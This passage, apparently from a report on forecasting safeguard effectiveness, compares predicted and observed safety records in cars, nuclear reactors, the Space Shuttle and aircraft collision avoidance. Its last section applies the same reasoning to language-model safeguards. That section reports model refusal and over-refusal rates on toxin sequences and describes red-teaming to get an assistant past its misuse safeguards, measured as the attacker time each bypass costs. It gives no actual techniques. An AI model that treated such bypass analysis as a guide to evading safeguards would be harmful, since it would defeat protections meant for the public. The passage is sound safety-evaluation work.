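In those records, the measured effect of stability control depends heavily on which crashes are counted. *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* lists Erke's (2008) combined analysis of eight studies, which found 49% fewer single-vehicle crashes but only 13% fewer head-on collisions. Sivinski (2011) found that American cars with stability control were involved in 23% fewer fatal crashes of all kinds, and in 56% to 74% fewer fatal rollovers, depending on the type of vehicle. A hypothetical 1995 prediction that stability control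 would "reduce crashes by 40%" could therefore now be judged too high, too low or about right.

Anti-lock brakes are the clearest example of a safety system that helped much less in real crashes than in track tests. They stop the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the car can still steer. In the tests, they shortened stops on wet roads and helped drivers keep control. But the US road safety agency NHTSA concluded in 2009 that they had close to no net effect on fatal crashes, although they reduced car crashes of all severities by about 6%. Cars with anti-lock brakes had fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, and with other vehicles on wet roads, but they ran off the road more often.

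Researchers have proposed several reasons. Many drivers had learned to pump the brakes, which defeats the system, and some released the pedal when they felt it vibrate. Steering may also have contributed to the extra crashes off the road. A car with locked wheels slides straight on even if the driver steers, but with anti-lock brakes, swerving in panic can send it into a ditch or a tree. Drivers may also have taken more risks. In a trial with Munich taxis, those with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, and observers noticed that they were driven more aggressively. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so driving about 5% faster cancels the benefit of a 10% shorter braking distance.

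It isn't clear how much each of these contributed, but none of them would show up when a trained driver brakes in a straight line from a fixed speed. The track tests correctly measured how well the brakes worked, but it was a mistake to treat the results as a prediction of what would happen on the road. Replaying old crashes in simulation has the same weakness, because the simulated driver approaches the danger at the original speed whether or not the car has the system.

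### Waymo's simulations and its field record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published both simulations and field data. In 2021, its researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. In the 52 simulations where the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, it avoided every crash. In the 39 where it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the rest, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo car from behind.

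The 100% figure is less impressive than it sounds because many of these crashes began with speeding or running a red light, and a car that obeys the rules avoids them in simulation without having to react to anything. Crashes in which someone else makes the mistake are a harder test. For these, Waymo's researchers added a second baseline in 2022, a model of a human driver who is never distracted or impaired. The software avoided 75% of the crashes that the real drivers had, and the model driver avoided 62.5%. Compared with the model driver, the software prevents one third of the crashes, because 25% remain instead of 37.5%.

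Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports Waymo's field data for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company counted 82% fewer crashes with injuries than for comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. The figure of 82% also appears in the simulations, but this is a coincidence. The simulations started from crashes that had killed someone, while the field figure covers every crash in which anyone was injured, however slightly. The field data also come from several cities and later versions of the software. They can't yet test a prediction about fatal crashes, because at the average American rate human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles.

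Waymo did both analyses itself, but TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent one by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The institute examined federal data on about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. This 68% reduction doesn't contradict Waymo's 82%, because the institute counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police, with or without injuries, and covered an earlier period. Its human baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the advantage over a careful driver would be smaller. In Austin, where Waymo was still testing, its cars had a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers, but over few miles.

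Some dangers appear in neither the simulations nor the crash counts. Sataua reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, after three of them had entered a closed construction zone and another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, so these events are not in its crash statistics. Replaying crashes between human drivers would not reveal them either. This is one reason why Fahrenkrog, Wang and colleagues, in *Prospective Safety Effectiveness Assessment of Automated Driving Functions*, recommend simulating longer stretches of traffic for automated cars, in which new kinds of conflict can arise.

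### What a fair check needs

Nobody used Waymo's simulations to predict a figure for its later field record, so comparing the two doesn't test the simulations. A testable prediction has to specify the outcome (such as crashes with any injury), the roads, the period, the version of the system and how to calculate the baseline. If analysts choose these after seeing the data, they can usually find a measure that agrees with the prediction, as the figures for stability control show. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT whom Sataua interviewed, points out that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly. A prediction for one version may therefore be out of date before there are enough crashes to test it.

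The number of crashes sets a limit on what a check can show. If analysts expect E crashes without the system and observe O with it, the estimated reduction and its approximate standard error are

reduction = 1 − O/E

standard error ≈ √O / E

This assumes that crashes are independent and the baseline is known. The table shows how easily the crash count could distinguish a predicted reduction of 70% from one of 80%.

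| Crashes expected without the system | Left after a 70% reduction | Left after an 80% reduction | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.5 | 5 | about 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | about 2 |
| 400 | 120 | 80 | about 4 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 200 | about 6 |

With 100 expected crashes, the two predictions are only just distinguishable. The distance needed to reach that number depends on the roads and the outcome counted. Fahrenkrog and colleagues calculate that an injury crash happens about once every 11.6 million kilometres on German motorways, so 100 of them would take more than a billion kilometres. The distance is much shorter in city traffic. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports Waymo's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. With the 82% reduction, this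 implies about 1,026 expected crashes and 185 actual ones. At that rate, 100 expected crashes take about 26 million miles.

The standard error of Waymo's figure is therefore about 1.3 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for the insurance institute's, which rests on roughly 64 crashes. Most of the remaining uncertainty in Waymo's figure comes from the baseline. If human drivers would have had 20% fewer crashes than Waymo assumes, the reduction would be 77.5% instead of 82%, a difference of more than three standard errors. More driving won't remove this error. But Waymo would have had to overestimate the baseline more than fivefold for the benefit to disappear. The data are therefore much better evidence that the cars reduce injury crashes than of the exact size of the reduction.

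Olleja tested two driver models from a UN regulation on automated lane keeping, both meant to represent a "competent and careful" human. In recorded near-crashes where another car cut in, one model generally reacted later than the real drivers had, and the other reacted substantially earlier. An automated car could therefore look safer or more dangerous than a careful human, depending on which model it was compared with.

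A company could easily meet all these conditions. Before launching in a new city, it could publish a prediction that a specific version of its software will have 75% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets, and let an outside body calculate the baseline, which is the number of such crashes expected of human drivers. When the baseline reaches 100, the prediction implies that the company's cars will have had about 25. If the prediction is right, the actual count could still vary by chance, but it would usually fall between 15 and 35. A count of 50 would show that the prediction was wrong, even though the cars would have had half as many injury crashes as expected of human drivers.

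## How well did risk forecasts in nuclear power, spaceflight and aviation hold up?

Nuclear engineers and NASA estimated the risks of reactors and spacecraft decades ago, and some of the accidents they were trying to predict have since happened. Their estimates can therefore be compared with the accident record, which was hardly possible for Waymo's simulations. But there have been so few accidents that the result depends a lot on chance and on which ones are counted.

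### The Reactor Safety Study

*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes how the US Atomic Energy Commission tried in the mid-1960s to calculate the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. A contractor estimated it at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. At the lower end, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before its first such accident. The commission didn't believe the estimate and blamed the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures.

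In 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission began a much larger study under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. More than 50 people worked on it for over three years, using event trees and fault trees to analyze two American reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). While the study was still a draft, the Atomic Energy Commission's head told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice.

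After complaints from Congress that the study made its results seem more certain than they were, the regulator asked seven experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method but concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They gave three reasons: too little data, no good way to quantify common-cause failures, and faulty statistics.

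The reviewers could not tell whether the estimate itself was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had chosen many cautious values and had given operators no credit for improvising, although the staff of the Browns Ferry plant had improvised during a fire in 1975. Both choices raised the estimated risk. But the team may have underestimated common-cause failures, and the reviewers were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people mattered as little as the team had concluded. The electricity industry's research institute was more confident, arguing in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the numerical results were probably too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

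### Which core melts count?

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compared the estimate with about 15,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide. It counted three accidents in which a core melted: Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011). The table shows its results and two other ways of counting.

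| What is counted | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three accidents | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times |
| The three melted reactors at Fukushima separately | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 6.7 times |
| All except Chernobyl | 2 | 15,000 | 1 in 7,500 | 2.7 times |
| Only the first two accidents, soon after they happened | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times |
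| Only accidents from risks known in 1975 | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 times |

Leaving out Chernobyl is defensible, because Rasmussen's team studied American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. A strict comparison would then also leave out the reactor-years of that design. Counting Fukushima as three events is harder to defend, since one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. The 1-in-2,000 figure is probably too high because it covers a period that ends soon after an accident.

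The last row matters most for judging the method. Benjamin and colleagues argue that the fault trees didn't cover the causes of the first two accidents. At Three Mile Island, the operators got too little information from the control room's instruments to diagnose the problem, and at Chernobyl, the operators took dangerous actions that no risk analysis of the time included. The forecast looks accurate without these two accidents, but leaving them out only tests the calculation for failures the analysts had thought of, and people who live near a reactor are also exposed to the failures they hadn't.

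Whether Fukushima came from a known risk is also debatable. An earthquake and the tsunami it caused led to the accident, and the reviewers had specifically doubted the study's conclusion that earthquakes hardly mattered. If Fukushima were excluded too, no accidents would be left, and almost no outcome could prove the forecast wrong.

Chance also makes the forecast hard to judge. If it was right, we would expect 0.75 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, and the probability of three or more would be about 4%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one accident in 24,000 reactor-years to one in 1,700. The predicted rate was therefore probably too low, perhaps by a factor of about four, but the record doesn't quite rule out the forecast.

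In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longstanding critic of the industry, objects more generally that plant risk studies assume every plant meets all safety requirements and has no design faults. In practice, more than a thousand violations and hundreds of design problems come to light each year.

### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart on the 25th Shuttle flight, in January 1986, after hot gas leaked through a seal in one of its solid-fuel rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, which would mean an expected loss of one Shuttle in nearly 300 years of daily launches. NASA's working engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100.

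NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the managers' estimate had been right, the probability of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. With the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been about 39%, so their estimate fits the whole record.

Feynman also described how a safety officer estimated the risk of solid-fuel rockets without modelling them. The officer found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. Allowing for early design errors that engineers had since fixed, Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 reasonable for mature rockets and slightly better than 1 in 100 achievable with great care. NASA's officials rejected the comparison with earlier rockets because those carried no crew. The Shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets on each flight, and one of the 270 failed, which is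 unsurprising if the failure rate was 1 in 100.

NASA's management put the risk of failure in the Shuttle's main engines at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman based his own estimate on test records, which showed about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implied a risk of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission from surprises alone.

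NASA later estimated how risky each shuttle flight had been, using what it had learned since. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell in steps, mostly after accidents. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a newspaper's summary of the NASA study, which put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011. Benjamin and colleagues give 1 in 12 for the first flight. By either account, even the engineers had been far too optimistic about the early flights.

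These retrospective figures are also calculations, though. If the risk of loss per flight was 1 in 9 and then 1 in 10, the Shuttle had about a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss, as it did. If the risk was 1 in 12 throughout, the chance was about 12%. Either NASA was lucky or the analysts, who knew about both accidents, overestimated the early risk.

Formal assessments of the Space Shuttle's risk were not consistently better than informal judgement. The early ones that Benjamin and colleagues list range from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000, and one from 1998 gave 1 in 234. Soon afterwards, a federal directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank. More foam then broke off and struck the spacecraft, which raised the total risk by about 80%, according to a retrospective estimate. Columbia was lost because a piece of foam damaged its wing. Williams,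 Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, attribute much of the optimism in the Shuttle assessments to the omission of human causes, such as inadequate testing. Their own method, which is based on such causes, gave a failure probability of 4.5% for the Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage, compared with 6.7% in practice. The closeness of these figures is weak evidence for the method, because 6.7% is equivalent to one failure in 15 flights, which is consistent with a true failure probability anywhere from 0.2% to 32%.

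### Collision warnings in aircraft

One aviation forecast concerns a single safeguard, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Most airliners carry TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. If both aircraft have it, the two units coordinate their instructions so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

Engineers can't wait for collisions to test such a system, so they use radar records to build a statistical model of how aircraft come close to each other. They generate a large number of encounters from it and simulate each one with and without TCAS. The usual measure is the risk ratio:

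risk ratio = P(near collision with TCAS) / P(near collision without TCAS)

A near collision usually means that two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The predicted benefit B is one minus the risk ratio. The ratio's numerator includes near collisions that TCAS fails to prevent and those it causes, for example when a climb instruction sends an aircraft into the path of another that would have passed safely above.

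The simulation also needs a model of the pilot. The standard model assumes that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared this assumption with radar records of real alerts around Boston. About 13% of pilots responded to a climb instruction as assumed. About 63% moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction.

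Suppose the risk ratio is 0.1 when pilots respond as assumed, 0.3 when they respond weakly, and 2 when they go the wrong way. Weighted by the Boston percentages, the average is about 0.68, so TCAS would remove 32% of the risk instead of 90%. These ratios are invented, and the real loss of protection is probably smaller, because many pilots ignore an instruction when they can see the other aircraft and know it is no danger. They may well behave differently in a real emergency.

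On 1 July 2002, however, a wrong-way response did contribute to a collision. A Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

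TCAS had given correct and compatible instructions, so a test of its logic with pilots who obeyed it would have counted the encounter as a success. The model left out the controller, who didn't know what TCAS had told the crews. The rules for pilots were also unclear about whether TCAS or the controller took priority. A similar conflict had occurred over Japan 17 months earlier, when a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS and two airliners carrying 677 people narrowly missed each other.

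TCAS could in principle have reversed its instructions when the Tupolev failed to climb, but the reversal logic worked badly when two aircraft descended together at almost the same height. European analysts had found this weakness before the accident. A later version of TCAS corrected it, and international rules now state clearly that pilots must follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instructions.

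The newer ACAS X replaces TCAS's hand-written rules with a table that a computer calculates in advance. Its designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, which Scheerer also used for adaptive systems. They assign a high penalty to a near collision and a low one to an alert, and the computer finds the instruction with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. The model can treat the pilot's delay as random instead of fixed, which favours instructions that still work if the pilot reacts late. Engineers then test the table on encounters from a more detailed model. The results would still not cover a controller who contradicts the system unless someone included that possibility in the simulation.

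### An industrial control system

For software, the closest match to the architecture models described earlier is a process control system from the engineering company ABB. Plants use it to monitor sensors and operate pumps, valves and heaters. Koziolek, Schlich and Bilich (2010) first reported on it in *A Large-Scale Industrial Case Study on Architecture-based Software Reliability Analysis*, and Koziolek, Schlich and colleagues (2011) describe a broader analysis in *An Industrial Case Study on Quality Impact Prediction for Evolving Service-Oriented Software*. The researchers divided the system's several million lines of code into eight subsystems and represented it as a Markov chain.

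The researchers could obtain all the numbers that the Markov chain needed. To estimate the failure probabilities, they took serious bugs that customers had reported since the release and ABB had fixed, and fitted a statistical model of how reliability grows as developers fix bugs. The transition probabilities came from a version of the system that recorded which subsystem called which over two days, according to SDQ-Wiki's *Reliability Prediction Case Study*.

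The analysis changed the priorities. Subsystem 8 had the highest estimated failure probability but contributed little to failures of the whole system. Subsystem 1 had the greatest influence because it processed most of the data and the others called it most often. Bug counts alone could not have shown this, and Koziolek and colleagues suggest using the result to decide where to test more.

They could not check the predicted reliability itself. The system rarely failed, so ABB would have had to make the proposed changes and then watch it for years. Instead, they compared the subsystems' estimated failure probabilities with the complexity of their code. The rank correlation was 0.64, but with so few subsystems, a result like this would occur by chance about one time in seven. They also built a second Markov model, whose result differed by 7%. This comparison mainly tests the software tools,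 since both models describe the same system with much the same data.

The second model also ranked the subsystems by influence in the same order. The two models' sensitivities differed by 1.3% on average, although some differed by about 85%. With eight subsystems, a single difference of 85% would put the average absolute difference above 10%, so large differences in opposite directions must have cancelled out. The matching order is therefore better evidence that the models agree than the 1.3% average.

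The same study predicted how busy the processors would be, with an average error of 10.7% in one use case and up to 40% in others. Engineers can measure this quantity in minutes, and there is little reason to expect predictions of failure rates to be more accurate.

The 2011 tools also couldn't represent backup components, hardware failures or fault tolerance, so Koziolek and colleagues could not have used them to predict the benefit of a safeguard. Real failure data helped them find the most influential part of an existing system, but it couldn't provide the coverage of a monitor that nobody had built.

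### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Missing failure modes affected all of these forecasts. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a general argument about what this means for very small calculated risks. Let X be the accident and A the statement that the analysis is sound. The analysis provides only P(X | A), the probability of the accident if the analysis is sound. The probability that people care about is

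P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

In their example, an analysis puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe would then have a probability of 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the calculated one. Making the calculation more precise wouldn't help, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw.

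Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is an optimistic estimate of the chance that an analysis is flawed. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1–2% of drug doses are wrong. An analysis can fail because of its theory, its model or its arithmetic. The Reactor Safety Study's model was flawed because it left out the possibility of misleading instruments. An arithmetical flaw destroyed a NASA Mars probe in 1999, when one program used imperial units and another expected metric.

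If a calculated risk of one in a billion is wrong, the true risk can be much higher but only very slightly lower. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary probabilities, a flaw in the analysis could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Allowing for such flaws also changes larger risk estimates less. In the monitor example with p = 0.01, the calculated residual risk was 0.00244. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed and the system is then as dangerous as it would be without the safeguard, the risk rises only to about 0.0025.

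A more difficult objection is that nobody knows P(X | not A). In the one-in-a-billion example, the total depends almost entirely on it:

| P(X \| not A) | Total risk |
|---|---|
| One in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| One in a million | 2 in a billion |
| One in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| One in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values are rarely available. The formula therefore can't give a better estimate than the calculated risk, but it shows that one in a billion is not a safe upper limit. The third row is not a finding that the risk is one in a million.

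A risk estimate can sometimes start from a reasonable value, such as the failure rate of earlier rockets or the risk without a safeguard, although a harmful safeguard could make the risk higher than that. Suppose a component fails once in 1,000 demands and a team calculates that its safeguards reduce the risk to one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and the safeguards don't work, the risk is about 1 in 100,000. There is no such record for experiments that nobody has done before. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which discusses how courts should treat such experiments, mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is lower than the rate at which any person or institution makes mistakes.

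A second analysis can reduce the problem if its flaws are independent of the first one's. But two teams that use the same accident records and the same list of failure modes may well miss the same things, just as separately written programs often fail on the same inputs.

### Weak spots and missing failure modes

Rasmussen's team was more successful at finding weak spots than at estimating the total risk. It found that small leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances such as a pump failure) mattered more than the sudden break of a large coolant pipe, on which regulators had concentrated. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that neither the regulator's research nor its rules adequately reflected this finding. In January 1979, the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a pump failed at Three Mile Island and a relief valve stuck open,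 creating a small leak. The operators misread the situation, and coolant escaped until part of the core melted.

The team had also identified the loss of all electrical power as an important danger. According to Bartel, the regulator took until 1988 to issue a rule about it. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut the plant off from the grid and the tsunami disabled most of the backup generators.

A risk model can rank failures correctly even when its estimate of the total risk is badly wrong. If every failure probability is three times too low, the most important failure is usually still the most important. But a failure mode gets no priority if the model omits it or the analysts consider it negligible. When Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the Shuttle's early risk as if neither accident had happened, the causes of the two accidents, rocket failure and debris, contributed very little. An analyst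 who had ranked the risks before the first flight would have told NASA to work on other risks.

The physical evidence was better than the ranking in this case. The rocket seals had shown erosion on several flights before Challenger. Officials argued that the hot gas had eroded the seals to only a third of the depth at which they would fail, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion, so it was a sign that they didn't understand the seal. A team that installs a monitor can apply Feynman's reasoning. If the monitor catches a kind of error that the architecture model leaves out, the monitor has worked, but the catch is also evidence against the model.

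Benjamin and colleagues propose leaving a margin for risks that nobody has identified. They estimate that the total risk was 4 to 10 times the calculated risk at the time of Rasmussen's study, and about 5 times the known risk for the Shuttle just before Challenger. For rockets, they used the ratio of early to later failure rates. It was about 10 for the Soviet Soyuz family, which engineers developed very hurriedly, and about 3 for the American Atlas. It was about 1 for Delta, which was based on an older rocket, Thor. Thor had failed in five of its first ten launches, and Delta's designers replaced its unreliable parts. The total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each new problem. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, likewise find that new rockets fail more often at first than risk assessments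 predict, because the assessments usually describe a mature vehicle.

These factors come from a few programmes and depend on hindsight, so they are a poor basis for an exact correction, but they suggest that different designs need different margins. If a new safeguard and one with a long record have the same calculated risk, the new one is probably more dangerous at first. If the limit is one failure in 10,000 demands, a proven design with a factor of 1 would need a calculated risk of 1 in 10,000, while a new design with a factor of 10 would need 1 in 100,000.

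## Can the effect of safeguards on language models be predicted?

The failure rates of a car's radar are fairly stable, because it rains about as often each year and the weather doesn't change in response to the radar. Conditions are less stable for a safeguard on a language model. Users can type anything, so nobody can list the conditions in a short table the way Scheerer listed brightness and blur. Some users try to defeat the safeguard and tell others how they did it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that attackers constantly adapt to new defences, which quickly makes risk models built on past data obsolete. Developers also replace the language model every few months, and the failure parameters change with it.

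*BioFirewall* (2026) shows how large that last change can be. Researchers gave three of Anthropic's Claude models the same biological sequences, some of them toxins, and counted how often each model refused to deal with them.

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |

If refusals count as alarms, the first column is the coverage and the second is the false-alarm rate. A team that measured both on Sonnet 5 and then switched to Opus 4.8 would expect more than five times as many false alarms as it got. The coverage also depends on whether refusals count as catches, since a model may refuse without recognising the danger. The share of toxins caught differs about tenfold between the two ways of counting.

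### From red-team effort to an estimate of misuse

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, measure a safeguard by how much extra time an attacker has to spend because of it. Their hypothetical developer wants to know how much an AI assistant would help novices cause one kind of large-scale harm. A novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt takes more than two weeks. The safeguards include training the assistant to refuse, classifiers that check requests and answers, identity checks and account bans.

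First, experts write a set of representative harmful requests. A red team (people the developer pays to attack its own system) then tries to get the assistant to answer them usefully. Each answer gets a score between 0 (no help) and 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). Plotting the requests fulfilled against the time spent gives a curve for each red teamer.

Red teamers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to find weaknesses, so the developer lets them continue, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty for each ban. To set the penalty, a second red team measures how long a banned user needs to regain access. If someone spends 40 hours on ten requests and would have been banned five times, with a penalty of eight hours per ban, the ten requests count as 80 hours of work.

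An "uplift model" then converts time into risk. If N is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, p(t) the probability of success after working for a time t, and w(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to work, the annual risk is

R = N · D · ∫ p(t) w(t) dt

The developer calculates R without the assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one. Experts estimate the first two success curves, partly from tests of what the assistant can do. The third follows from the red team's results:

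p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time the novice needs to get r requests past them. With safeguards, the novice takes longer to reach the same probability of success.

In the following example, the safeguards make all work with the assistant take three times as long. Someone is therefore as likely to have succeeded after three months with the protected assistant as after one month with the unprotected one.

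| Time before giving up | Share of attempts | Success without assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 6 months | 20% | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Average | | 0.4% | 4% | 1% |

With 20 attempts a year and $100 million of damage per success, the annual risk is $8 million without the assistant, $80 million with the unprotected assistant and $20 million with the protected one. The safeguards remove 75% of the total risk, or 83% of the risk the assistant adds. A developer who reports a benefit should state whether it is a share of the total risk or of the added risk.

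The model assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order however long the safeguards delay them. With very strong safeguards, the formula can then give a lower risk than with no assistant at all, because it has novices wasting months on an assistant that refuses to help. Real novices would give up and work without it, so the developer should not let the third curve fall below the first. The model also fixes the number of attempts. If the assistant led people to make 30 attempts a year instead of 20, the risk it adds would rise from $12 million to $22 million. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative.

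A larger problem is that far more people use an assistant than test it. Suppose each of 20 red teamers has a 1% chance of finding a general way around the safeguards, and each of 50,000 curious users has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The red team then has an 18% chance of finding one, while at least one user almost certainly will. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teaming to continue after release, and they simulated what would happen if all the safeguards suddenly stopped working. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because attempts take a long time. A developer who can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would be in time.

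That result depends on the kind of harm. If a few days of access were enough to cause it, one month would be far too slow. Clymer and colleagues describe the calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and nobody has compared its output with actual misuse. The calculation may be most useful for showing how quickly a developer must be able to respond.

### Expert estimates of cyber risk

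SaferAI has led the most detailed attempt to put numbers into such a model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) counts this work among the foundations of the field. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each kind, it multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. In one scenario, ten criminal groups each attack 200 small companies a year with ransomware. Without AI, 6.4% of the attacks succeed and each success costs about $0.8 million, so the annual damage is about $102 million.

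The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities that each step of the attack succeeds, given that the previous step did. A Bayesian network links these probabilities and the other factors to an AI model's score on one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. Analysts can use the network to estimate how the risk would change if attackers had a model that could solve harder tasks.

No data connect benchmark scores to real attacks, so the researchers asked 43 experts for estimates, and nine took part. For each factor and each level of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates for the ransomware scenario. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated everything again. According to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000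 for a single scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts with different backgrounds.

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. The table gives some of the resulting ranges for the ransomware scenario, based on the simulated experts and the AI of late 2025.

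| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 3.7 | 12 | 58 |
| Probability of getting into the network | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Probability of running harmful software there | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Probability of gaining wider access rights | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.84 million |

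The number of groups alone varies by a factor of about 16. The probability of completing all three steps in the table ranges from 0.3%, with each step at its low value, to 81%, with each at its high value. These extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, but someone who misjudges how useful AI is to attackers will probably misjudge all three steps in the same direction.

Murray and colleagues used Borgonovo's delta index to find out what drives the uncertainty. The index measures how much the whole distribution of the output changes, on average, when one input becomes known. All four factors contributed similarly, so no single measurement would remove most of the uncertainty. In the monitor example, a team could remove most of the uncertainty about the benefit by testing the AI component.

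The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' figures implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

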